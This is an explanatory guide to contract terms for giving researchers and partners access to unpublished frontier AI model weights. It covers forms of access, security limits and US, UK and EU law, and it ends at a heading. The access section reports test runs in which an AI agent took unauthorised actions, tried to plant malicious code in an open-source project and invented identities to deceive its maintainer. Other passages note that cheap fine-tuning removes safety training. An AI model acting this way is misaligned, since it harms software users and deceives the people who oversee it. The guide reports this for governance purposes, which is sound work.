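# Contract terms for researcher and partner access to frontier AI model weights

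## Choosing what kind of access to give

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without involving the company that trained it. By November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time), while OpenAI and Google had published only the weights of less capable models.

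Many outsiders want more access to an unpublished model than paying customers get. University researchers want to study its internal workings, evaluators want to test it for dangerous abilities before release, companies want to run it for their own clients, and governments want to inspect it. An access agreement is any contract or licence that lets an outsider use, inspect or hold a model on stated terms. Whoever drafts one should settle the form of access before the wording, because the form affects how the developer can enforce the terms. Some forms let the developer enforce a rule with its own machines, but if the recipient holds a copy of the weights, the developer has to rely on the recipient's promise and on the courts if that promise is broken.

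### What changes when a copy leaves

When someone queries a model over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can log requests, filter answers, fix a fault for all users at once and close an account. It can't do any of this to a copy of the weights that someone else holds. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call the release of weights one-directional, because a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back. It also can't see what people do with the model or trace misuse to its source. Z.ai, which publishes its own weights, co-wrote the framework, so closed developers are not the only ones raising these concerns.

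Tse and colleagues are writing about public release. Giving a copy to one university differs from public release only in how many people hold the weights, and that number can grow quickly. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the defence think tank RUSI, classifies the leak as accidental exposure and criticises the lack of restrictions on the files Meta sent out.

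The holder of a copy can also remove the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a little further training (fine-tuning) undoes much of that work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a Llama model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers can use weights they hold to look for flaws in similar closed models. A leaked research version could therefore help someone attack the commercial one.

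*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises a fair objection to all this. It points out that researchers broke a closed OpenAI model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through the company's own fine-tuning interface. On these figures the attack on the closed model was cheaper, though the two models differ too much for a strict comparison. The cost of an attack is therefore a poor reason for treating a copy of the weights differently. A better reason is that the developer can still respond after someone alters a model through an interface. The altered model sits on the developer's servers, where the developer can inspect the training examples, delete the altered model and cut off the customer's access.

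Tightly restricting access also has drawbacks. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that it can delay safety research while models are still low-risk enough to study cheaply, and can leave decisions about the technology to a few people or organizations.

### Five forms of access

The list below runs from the form that exposes the developer least to the one that exposes it most.

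1. **The ordinary interface.** The outsider sends prompts and receives answers, with the same safeguards as any customer. Even this carries some risk of theft, because a recipient can train another model on the answers until it acquires similar abilities, a practice called distillation.
2. **An interface with extra information or fewer safeguards.** The developer may show log-probabilities (the model's scores for each possible next word) or the model's raw reasoning. It may also switch off its filters, or supply a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse.
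3. **Fine-tuning.** The outsider supplies training examples, and the developer's servers produce an altered model, which stays there.
4. **Work on the weights inside a secure research environment.** The owner runs the computers. Researchers can examine and change the model's internals, but they cannot freely copy files out.
5. **A copy on the recipient's machines.**

Giving a partner access to a model with fewer safeguards raises more concern about what happens during tests than about theft. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes cyber tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, turned internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 model was involved in 17 of them. One AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source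 project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code and investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations. Because these incidents happened without any transfer of weights, an agreement for this form of access needs rules about where the tests run and what they can reach.

The secure research environment is the newest of the five and the least proven. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot in which two evaluators tested a Gemini model inside enclaves, sealed sections of a computer whose contents even its operator cannot read. The pilot kept the weights hidden from the evaluators and their prompts hidden from Google DeepMind. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial with Anthropic staff that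 used an open-source model as a stand-in. Both tested a model's answers. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has a design for work on a model's internals. According to Tinfoil (2026), which sells the hosting and is therefore an interested party, the design lets researchers capture and steer a model's internal values while controls restrict outgoing data.

The list is ordered by loss of control, and ranking by a different concern would change the order. Hurel and colleagues asked 39 experts about access to closed models and rated each type of access against several threats. Permission to read the weights scored high for theft. Permission to change them scored only medium for theft but high for tampering, removal of safeguards and harmful use, which made it the riskiest type overall. These ratings are expert judgement from a project Google supported, and the report calls them indicative. Still,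 they show why a grant should specify separately whether the recipient may read the weights and whether it may change them.

### Access levels, and what research needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels of access for testing a model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to do the work, and each higher level includes what the lower ones give.

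| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Queries, including to helpful-only versions; raw reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt, topics left out of training, brief statements about internal tests, a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model of low risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; log-probabilities; control over how the model picks words | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days | A large jump in capability |
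| AL3, "white-box" | Internal values (activations) and training signals (gradients); fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines; the filters themselves | Full internal test reports; a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | The release decision depends on the result, or privacy tools can protect the model |

Even AL1 gives much more access than a customer gets, and outside evaluators have often had less than AL1. Apollo Research and the UK institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think every frontier company could provide AL2. For AL3, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box work on a closed model. The nearest precedent may be the employee-level access that Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, in 2024.

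The label AL3 is too ambiguous to use alone in a contract. Charnock and colleagues note that white-box work can be done through an interface or on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the developer. Hurel and colleagues, who borrow the scale, define AL3 as full access to the weights, architecture and training data. If an agreement grants "AL3 access" without further detail, the parties could dispute whether the evaluator may have a copy of the weights, so the drafter should list the permitted functions.

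The access researchers need depends on the kind of research they do. Bucknall and Trager (2023) analysed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Of the 15 papers that evaluated models, five relied entirely on an API, an interface that lets one program query another. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as their users want) or the 25 on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) did so. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning a model. Reading and changing a model's internal values was most common in the interpretability papers.

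Roughly, tests of behaviour need AL1, work on training methods needs AL2, and interpretability needs AL3. But the papers all date from before mid-April 2023, so some of this pattern must reflect what interfaces offered at the time. Bucknall and Trager describe research on model internals that does not require seeing them. A researcher can switch off one part of a model and watch the behaviour change without learning the values in that part. Much interpretability research could in principle run inside a secure environment, if someone builds a good one.

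A copy of the weights can also be too little for some projects. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), weights are enough for many interpretability questions, but questions about how training data shaped a model often require the data itself or snapshots saved during training. Eight of Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviewees complained that they lacked simpler information, such as which model they were querying and how its maker had trained it. A short disclosure may help researchers in that position more than the weights would.

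Sometimes an agreement for closed weights is unnecessary because an open model will do. In 2023, several interviewees found open models too weak to show the behaviour they wanted to study. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that the gap between open and closed models has since narrowed sharply. An applicant for closed weights should have to explain why an open model isn't enough.

### The parties and the parts of an agreement

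A developer will usually have several access agreements running at once. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) gives the example of a company that shares its weights with a government safety institute, offers fine-tuning to trusted researchers and limits the public to a chat interface. Four kinds of recipient are common. Academics want time and the freedom to publish. Outside evaluators need separate terms that protect their independence from the company they are judging. Commercial partners run the model for profit and have customers of their own. Governments may be testers or customers, and they can also change the rules for everyone else.

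Whoever the recipient is, the agreement has seven basic parts.

- **Grant:** which version of the model, in which form, and whether the recipient may read the weights, change them, or both. Researchers have requests here as well. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) asks developers for stable versions, since an experiment on a model that changes halfway through is worth little, and for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith.
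- **Purpose:** the project the access is for, and what falls outside it. Hurel and colleagues would have the contract prohibit collecting outputs for distillation.
- **People:** who may use the access, by name or by role, and who vets them. Nationality can matter overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, its own employees included, and the company cut off all customers rather than try to sort them. A university team with members from five countries needs a clause for that day.
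- **Security:** where the work happens and how the recipient protects what it receives. Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory assessment of the recipient's security before access begins.
- **Publication:** what the researchers may print, what the developer may ask to see first, and how soon they must report a dangerous finding.
- **Audit:** the records each side keeps, and who may inspect them.
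- **Ending:** the expiry date, the grounds for stopping early, and the return or destruction of whatever the recipient holds. Old accounts belong here too, because an evaluation login that nobody closed is a way in for a thief.

### Twelve researchers and 400 gigabytes

In a hypothetical case, twelve named researchers at two universities want access for 18 months to an unpublished model with 400 billion parameters, to study how it represents facts internally. At one byte per parameter, the weights are a 400 GB file, which an ordinary university link of 1 gigabit per second (125 megabytes per second) can transfer in about 53 minutes. If the universities hold a copy, an attacker with one stolen password could take the whole file in that time.

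If the researchers work in a secure environment that lets out 1 GB a day, extracting the same file takes 400 days. An 18-month term is about 548 days, so an insider who used the whole allowance every day would finish nearly five months before it ended. Compressing the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, would cut the time to 200 days. A limit of 100 MB a day would raise it to 4,000 days for the full file and 2,000 for the compressed one, both far longer than the term.

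The limit also restricts legitimate research. Suppose the model has 100 layers and its state at each layer is 16,000 numbers of two bytes each. The internal values for one word then take up about 3.2 MB, so the 100 MB allowance covers about 31 words a day. The researchers would have to do their analysis inside and take out charts and tables, which staff can read before release. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), weights stay in isolated enclaves with a similar outbound limit, and anything larger leaves on encrypted physical media. The agreement could use the same method for exceptions.

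Here is what the seven parts have to do in each case.

| Part | Secure research environment | Copy at the two universities |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Accounts on one version of the model | A licence to hold, run and alter a file |
| Purpose | The developer approves jobs and can read the log | The researchers promise to keep to the project |
| People | Twelve logins, which the developer can close | The universities promise to keep everyone else out |
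| Security | The developer's own systems, plus care with passwords | Two universities must meet a standard that the developer sets and cannot run |
| Publication | Staff check each file before it leaves; papers still need a clause | The clause is the only control |
| Audit | The developer reads its own records | The developer needs a right to visit and to demand records |
| Ending | Accounts expire on the last day | The universities delete the file and certify it; a forgotten backup stays invisible |

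Researchers who work in the developer's environment will want to draft some of the contract terms themselves, because they depend on the developer for access throughout the 18 months and it can watch what they do. They will want a guaranteed period of access, a model version that does not change during that time, and a limit on who in the company may read their logs. A copy of the weights would give them all of this without contract terms, which is one legitimate reason to ask for a copy.

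The environment looks like the better choice for this project, provided it supports the experiments the team wants to run. Where the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest a sustained trial in a secure, closely monitored interface. A few months of this would show the developer how the twelve people work before it makes a decision it cannot reverse. If the universities do receive a copy of the weights, every entry in the right-hand column depends on a legal right to enforce it, and it is not obvious what that right is for model weights.

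## Finding the legal right that the agreement rests on

A software license permits something that copyright law would otherwise forbid, and the software company can sue for infringement if the customer goes beyond the permission. A developer of model weights may not be able to do this, because no court has settled whether copyright covers weights. An access agreement can also rest on trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner keeps confidential, and on contract law, which enforces promises. Copyright applies to everyone, trade secret law to people who knew or should have known that they were handling someone's secret, and a contract only to those who agreed to it. Most of the court decisions on these questions are American.

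### Copyright

US copyright requires a human author. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) treats this as a threshold rule and traces it to *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that an AI system had made on its own. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, according to Garrett Ham's blog. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office had confirmed its position that copyright can protect AI-assisted work in which a person's own expression is evident, but not work "where the expressive elements are determined by a machine", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence and copyright*.

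Those rulings concern pictures and text, but Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, apply the same reasoning to weights. Engineers choose the training data and the method, and then an automated process sets billions of numbers. The Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an AI system to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think that training a model involves about as little authorship, and perhaps less. They also point out that copyright excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", which weights appear to be because they turn an input into an output. *Shadow Derivatives*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes this exclusion as a deliberate policy choice that keeps functional knowledge free. If so, a court has little reason to extend copyright to weights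 just because they are expensive to make.

A developer has some arguments on the other side:

- **Weights resemble compiled software.** Courts protect a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, even though people can't read it. Someone who takes a model's weights also copies the entire file, not just a useful method. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code translates something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights.
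- **The developer selected the training data.** An original selection of material can have its own copyright. But developers gather most of their data with automated tools, and a copyright in the selection would not obviously extend to a model trained on it.
- **The weights contain the developer's own writing.** A developer could train a model to memorise text that it owns, then claim that every copy of the weights includes a copy of the text. This would be a risky thing to argue in court, because authors are suing AI companies on the theory that weights contain copies of their books.

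*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains the risk in that last argument. If a model contains a copy of a protected work in the legal sense, making or downloading the model infringes the copyright. The Copyright Office said in 2025 that anything contained in weights is a fixed copy, though the paper notes that the Office cited no case for this. By contrast, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the weights of an image model were not infringing copies, as IP Defender's *UK Court Rules AI Model Weights Not Infringing Copies* reports. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) discusses a preliminary ruling that a Munich court issued on 31 July 2026 in a case against the music generator Suno. These cases are not authority on the developer's own copyright, because a finding that a model contains a songwriter's lyrics gives the songwriter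 a claim but gives the developer no rights.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports no settled precedent on whether weights qualify for copyright protection, and considers it unlikely that they do. Meta came closest to testing the point after its LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies. Henderson and Lemley write that Meta gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

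An access agreement can still include a licence to whatever copyright exists. This does no harm and would help if a court unexpectedly held that copyright protects the weights. Copyright probably does cover the code that runs the model, and may cover the documentation, but neither gives the developer much control, since a recipient can run the same weights with other software.

### Trade secrets

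Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by a litigator at a Boston law firm, concludes that frontier weights "comfortably satisfy" this test. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post by the trade secret scholar Camilla Hrdy, answers only "potentially". Hrdy prefers trade secrecy to patents mainly because companies can easily keep this kind of information secret. She adds that a trade secret needs no human author, so automated training doesn't weaken a trade secret claim as it does a copyright claim.

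Reasonable measures can include both security and contracts. According to Hrdy's post, courts give considerable weight to passwords, other security and terms that restrict use. Greenberg Traurig describes a software case in which the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found a company's allegations about secrecy sufficient because the company had required employees to sign confidentiality agreements. An access agreement therefore gives the developer promises it can enforce and evidence that it treated the weights as a secret.

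The owner of a trade secret can share it with a few people who accept a duty of confidence and still keep the right. According to Legal Era, disclosing it to people with no such duty extinguishes the right, a principle from the Supreme Court case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. A federal court in California relied on that case when it dismissed a trade secret claim against OpenAI. Rebecca Trinidad, who sued without a lawyer, claimed that the company had taken AI "frameworks" she developed in conversations with ChatGPT. EACCNY reports that the court dismissed the claim on 5 January 2026 because she had not alleged any reasonable measures to keep the frameworks secret.

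The same principle applies to a developer that emails a download link to a university on Monday and gets the signed confidentiality agreement back on Friday. It also explains why trade secret law does not protect weights that the developer has published, since publication discloses them to everyone. A company that releases an open model may still keep its training methods secret.

Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) warns that a claim may fail under both contract and trade secret law if the terms don't clearly impose continuing limits on use, disclosure, retention and the training of other models. The warning draws on a dispute in which OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, accused a rival, Pathway Medical, of using a healthcare provider's identification number to get into its service and of ignoring the terms of use. A general sentence about "confidential information" doesn't clearly cover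 a fine-tuned version that a recipient keeps after the project ends, so the agreement should say that altered versions are confidential too.

### Contract, and who has agreed

A contract can cover model weights even if nobody has a property right in them, as long as the parties agreed to it. A signature is the clearest proof of agreement, and US courts generally accept a click on a box marked "I agree". Henderson and Lemley set out how the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ranks forms of agreement weaker than a signature. The court enforces terms that the user had to click to accept, but not terms that are merely posted somewhere on a website. Sign-in pages with a notice near the button that use is subject to terms fall between the two, and may or may not bind the user.

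Meta and Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, require people to click to accept terms before downloading weights from their official pages. But other people re-upload the files, often with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of these copies may not have agreed to anything. Including a licence file with the weights doesn't solve this problem. The missing agreement would matter less with ordinary software, because someone who ignores the licence has no permission to copy the program and infringes its copyright by doing so. But if weights have no copyright, nobody needs permission to copy them.

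Even a valid contract binds only its parties. If a company agrees not to use a model for surveillance and then gives the weights to a police contractor, the developer can sue the company, but the contractor has promised nothing. A pass-through clause would require the company to get the same promise from the contractor. If the company fails to get it, the developer still has a contract claim only against the company.

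A university's signature binds the university but does not by itself make its researchers personally liable, and a professor who signs alone may have no authority to bind the university. The safest course is to have an authorised officer sign for the institution and each named researcher sign a short personal undertaking.

### Conditions and promises

Even if a court held that copyright protects a set of weights, the developer could not treat every breach of the licence as infringement. US courts distinguish a condition, which limits the permission itself, from a promise, which the recipient can break while still having permission to use the work.

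The Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free software for model railways. Robert Jacobsen's group let anyone copy and change its files "provided that" they recorded their changes and met certain other terms. Jacobsen alleged that Matthew Katzer's company had put parts of the files into a commercial product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a record of its changes. The trial judge thought this was at most a broken promise and refused an injunction. The appeals court disagreed and sent the case back. It held that "provided that" usually creates a condition under California law, and that the terms had economic value even though the software was free, because they led later users back to Jacobsen's project.

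In the Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), more careful wording of the terms of use would not have saved Blizzard's copyright claim. Blizzard owned the online game World of Warcraft and banned programs that played it on a customer's behalf. MDY had sold about 120,000 licences for one such program, Glider. A computer copies the game into its memory whenever someone plays, so a player who broke the terms was arguably making an unlicensed copy. The court rejected this theory because nothing in the terms made the permission to copy depend on obeying the ban, so the ban was only a promise. The court added that a breach can infringe copyright only if it is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work, and Glider neither copied nor altered the game.

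The judges borrowed an earlier case's example of a licence that allows someone to make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe the copyright, but reading those pages would only breach the contract, because copyright doesn't include a right to control reading. The judges feared that without this distinction, a software owner could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

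For model weights, a clause against passing on copies or distributing altered versions could therefore be a condition. A clause against writing phishing emails would probably remain a promise however the drafter worded it, because writing an email with a model has no connection to the right to copy or distribute the weights. So even a developer that won the argument about copyright would gain much more control over the spread of the weights than over what people do with them.

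A drafter who wants a term to work as a condition should say so in the grant, for example by stating that the developer permits copying "provided that" the copies stay on the two listed systems. A heading is not enough to make a term a condition. Blizzard's ban appeared under the title "Limitations on Your Use of the Service", and the court found that the title did not change the ban's meaning.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

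A developer without a copyright would probably rely on contract instead. In the United States, a contract claim can fail because contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act preempts (displaces) state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts allow a state-law claim if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Judges disagree about whether a contractual promise counts as such an element.

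The case most favourable to developers is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which the Seventh Circuit decided in 1996. ProCD sold a telephone directory on CD-ROM under a licence that barred commercial use, and Matthew Zeidenberg put the listings online commercially. Telephone listings are facts, which copyright doesn't protect. The court enforced the licence anyway, reasoning that a contract between two parties differs from a right against the world, and many courts follow the decision. A developer would be in a similar position if copyright turns out not to protect its weights.

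The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying the transcriptions through an intermediary and showing them in search results. The songwriters and their publishers held the copyright, so Genius sued for breach of its terms of service instead. The court held that copyright law overrode the claim because Genius wanted to control copying.

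Both decisions concern express preemption, in which a judge compares the state claim with the rights listed in the statute. *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) was decided on conflict preemption, in which a judge asks whether enforcing state law would obstruct Congress's aims. Bright Data collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold the data. X did not own the posts, and its users had given it a licence to show them but no right to exclude others. Judge William Alsup, of a federal trial court in California, held that X could not use its terms to create a private copyright system for this material. Enforcing them would have denied Bright Data a fair use defence and restricted information that Congress had left free.

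*X Corp.* is a trial court ruling, so it doesn't bind other judges. It could still influence courts that follow *ProCD*, because the *ProCD* judges never ruled on conflict preemption, even though the parties argued it.

### Henderson and Lemley's argument, clause by clause

Henderson and Lemley build on these cases to argue that many terms attached to AI models are weaker than they look. They reason that because weights and outputs lack copyright, a developer can't make permission to copy depend on following its terms, as open-source programmers do. It has to sue for breach of contract, where it faces preemption and, for some clauses, competition law. Even if it wins, the judgment doesn't bind people who never agreed to the contract.

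Several other laws also fail to provide the right. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a person with lawful access doesn't violate the US anti-hacking statute by breaking the rules on use. The law against circumventing digital locks protects only copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office has taken the view that getting round a model's safety training isn't circumvention. Older claims for interference with a computer generally require harm to the computer itself.

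The argument applies with different force to different clauses. Henderson and Lemley consider three kinds.

**Bans on competition** are the most vulnerable. Many developers forbid customers to train rival models on their outputs. Henderson and Lemley find this almost identical to *Genius*, because in both cases the company wants to control how others copy and build on material it doesn't own. Such a clause may also break competition law, which treats making customers promise not to compete more strictly than refusing to serve them. Developers who defend their own training on other people's work as fair use will also struggle to justify banning others from training on theirs.

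**Bans on commercial use** are more likely to be enforceable, particularly when they apply to weights. A court might treat such a ban as an indirect way of charging business users, and a promise to pay usually survives express preemption. Courts that follow *ProCD* would almost certainly enforce the ban. The Second Circuit might not if the forbidden "use" amounts to copying. A commercial motive does not help under conflict preemption, since Judge Alsup counted X's wish to be paid against it. Henderson and Lemley observe that a company wanting payment could simply ask for it, whereas a ban excludes competitors whatever they would pay. A developer worried about this could charge a fee for commercial use instead of prohibiting it.

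**Bans on harmful use** have the most ways to avoid being overridden by copyright law. A clause against impersonating real people protects privacy, and a clause against malicious code protects public safety, so each differs from a claim about copying. Judge Alsup accepted that state privacy laws can coexist with copyright law. But the clause has to be specific. The image-generation company Midjourney once threatened to recover its costs from users who infringed other people's copyrights. Henderson and Lemley think copyright law would probably override a claim like that, because it is about copying.

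### Testing the argument

Henderson and Lemley's account of copyright is persuasive, but it creates a problem for their account of preemption. Express preemption applies only to material within the general subject matter of copyright. A developer that loses on copyright because weights are purely functional could defend its contract by arguing that they therefore fall outside that subject matter, which would leave state law free to protect them. The Eleventh Circuit accepted a similar argument about ideas in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding* (2004). Henderson and Lemley think the decision was wrong. They cite the law's drafting history, which indicates that state claims over a work can be preempted even if the work is too unoriginal for copyright protection. But they concede that no court has decided whether a machine-made work falls within the subject matter of copyright.

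A developer might also have a trade secret claim against someone who distils its model through millions of queries, by analogy with cases on data scraping. Hrdy's *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* notes that courts in software cases have treated scraping as an improper way to obtain secrets, especially where the terms of use forbid it. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020, discussed by Beck Reed Riden), the defendants used a bot to take more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The Eleventh Circuit held that this could be improper even though anyone was free to look up a single quote. A Rutgers summary of Hrdy's work points out that a trade secret claim could reach third parties who are not bound by the contract.

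Hrdy objects to that result, arguing that federal law protects reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) and that state law can't use standard terms to turn it into theft. Beck Reed Riden says the effect of terms of use on this question is open. The reply is therefore much stronger for stolen weights than for outputs, since a thief who copies the weights has taken the secret itself and can't describe that as studying a product.

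Lawyers also tell clients to take these licences seriously. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies that use open models, calls licensing the threshold issue and advises checking every restriction before deployment. This advice is evidence of how cautious companies behave, but little evidence of how a judge would rule. Henderson and Lemley agree that a company may obey a doubtful term to avoid a lawsuit. Such caution does not protect against someone who intends harm.

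### A signed agreement over secret weights

*The Mirage* is mainly about terms that companies post for millions of people. A negotiated agreement with a university or laboratory differs in several ways that matter to the paper's argument.

Assent is hardly in doubt when both sides' lawyers have negotiated a document and officers have signed it. Preemption is also less likely to be a problem. Judge Alsup directed his ruling at standard terms imposed on the public and expressly distinguished "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties." A developer could cite that remark, though it isn't a holding. Henderson and Lemley suggest that courts might limit *ProCD*'s protection to traditional signed contracts, which would still cover this kind of agreement.

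A developer that keeps its weights confidential also differs from Genius and X, which tried to control material they had put on public web pages. The developer is enforcing a duty of confidence, which copyright doesn't involve, and trade secret law has so far avoided preemption. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms may hold where the user actually entered into an agreement, especially in the Seventh Circuit.

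Signing an agreement doesn't remove every legal problem. The Second Circuit also let copyright law override contract claims in *Universal Instruments v. Micro Systems Engineering* (2019), a dispute between two companies. A clause that permanently bars a university from working on a competing model would still raise competition concerns, and California voids most agreements not to compete. Calling an agreement a "research licence" doesn't make it a negotiated contract either. If ten thousand people obtain the weights by clicking the same form, a court may treat the terms as standard terms and may also doubt that the weights are still secret.

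Given these weaknesses, the central promises should cover confidentiality, purpose, security and return of the file, and any ban on copying should be tied to keeping the secret. Even a modest fee adds a promise to pay. A clause sending disputes to a federal court in Illinois would let the developer rely on *ProCD*, while a New York forum would expose it to *Genius*. Doubtful restrictions belong in separate clauses, so that a court can strike one and leave the rest. Including many of them could become risky, because *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes penalties for companies that accumulate unenforceable terms.

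### England and the European Union

English law favors the developer on two points. It has no equivalent of federal preemption, so a court would not refuse to enforce a promise about weights merely because it resembles copyright. Section 9(3) of the UK's copyright statute also protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, treating whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. A company that trains a model could fit that description, but it would still have to show that weights are the kind of work the statute covers. In March 2026 the UK government proposed removing this protection, though AIMultiple notes that it stays in force until Parliament changes the law.

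English law normally requires each side of a contract to give something in return, so a free licence to a university may appear not to be binding. The university's promises of confidentiality and reporting probably meet this requirement, but the parties can remove the doubt by signing the agreement as a deed, a formal document that binds without any exchange. Even without a contract, English courts can also stop a third party from using or disclosing information that it received knowing it was confidential.

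The EU's database right protects investment in collecting data even when the result isn't creative. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, asks whether it could cover weights. One reason for doubt is that a database must consist of independent items that a user can access individually, and a single weight means almost nothing without the others. Another is that the EU's top court has held that the right protects investment in obtaining existing data, not in creating new data, and training creates the weights. Even if weights qualified, only makers based in the EU could hold the right, which rules out most frontier developers.

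The lack of a database right can help a developer in the EU. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a website had taken flight data from the airline's pages in breach of the airline's terms. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU database law limits contracts only for the databases it protects. If neither copyright nor the database right covers a database, its owner may restrict use by contract, subject to national law. An American judge following *Genius* would reason in nearly the opposite way. EU trade secret rules resemble the US ones, and they let a contract restrict reverse engineering by someone who lawfully holds a product.

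### The twelve researchers lose the file

Suppose the developer gave the two universities in the earlier example a copy of the 400-billion-parameter model's weights, and both signed a confidentiality agreement. In the ninth month, a researcher puts the 400 GB file in a personal cloud folder so she can work from home, and leaves the link open to anyone. A stranger finds the link and downloads the weights.

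| Claim under US law | The university that employs her | The researcher | The stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Strong, if the agreement covers security and makes the university answerable for its staff | Only if she signed a personal undertaking | None, because the stranger promised nothing |
| Trade secret | Possible, if a court treats her disclosure as the university's | Good, since she knew of the duty and disclosed the file | Only if the stranger knew or had reason to know that the file was someone's secret |
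| Copyright | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful, though it would be the one claim that needs neither agreement nor knowledge |

The contract claim against the university is the most dependable of these, because the developer only has to show that the university broke its promise to keep the file on approved machines, not that anyone meant to disclose a secret. If the university is an American state university, however, state immunity may block federal copyright and trade secret claims for damages, and state law decides whether the developer can sue for breach of contract. The developer should settle that before delivery, with a waiver if state law allows one.

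The developer's options against the stranger depend on what the stranger had reason to know. A start-up that downloads a folder labelled "confidential, do not distribute" has reason to know what it is taking, but a student who finds the same weights six months later, renamed and under an open-source licence, probably doesn't. Beck Reed Riden raises the same doubt about businesses that build on openly shared models that someone else made by improper distillation, because the law on innocent recipients is based on the assumption that secrets pass through identifiable people and fits poorly when they spread in public files.

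Before a leak, the developer can strengthen its legal position by putting a confidentiality notice in the weight files, where a downloader is likely to see it. After a leak, it should notify hosting sites and known holders at once. US law can apply to a person who got a secret through someone else's mistake if that person learns of the mistake before materially changing position, for example by building a product on the secret. But once the weights have spread so widely that they are generally known, they are no longer a secret, and neither trade secret law nor contract law covers a newcomer who downloads them.

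## Writing a research licence for weights the recipient will hold

A developer that hands over a copy of its weights can borrow wording from licences already in use. The French developer Mistral AI and the chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) each publish a research licence. Researchers can use Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* form to apply for the weights of a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) cover a related model that interprets DNA. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, from July 2026, lets most people use a large language model for any lawful purpose. All five models are either public or open to a wide class of applicants, so a drafter with a secret frontier model should be selective about which terms to copy.

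### The LLaMA leak

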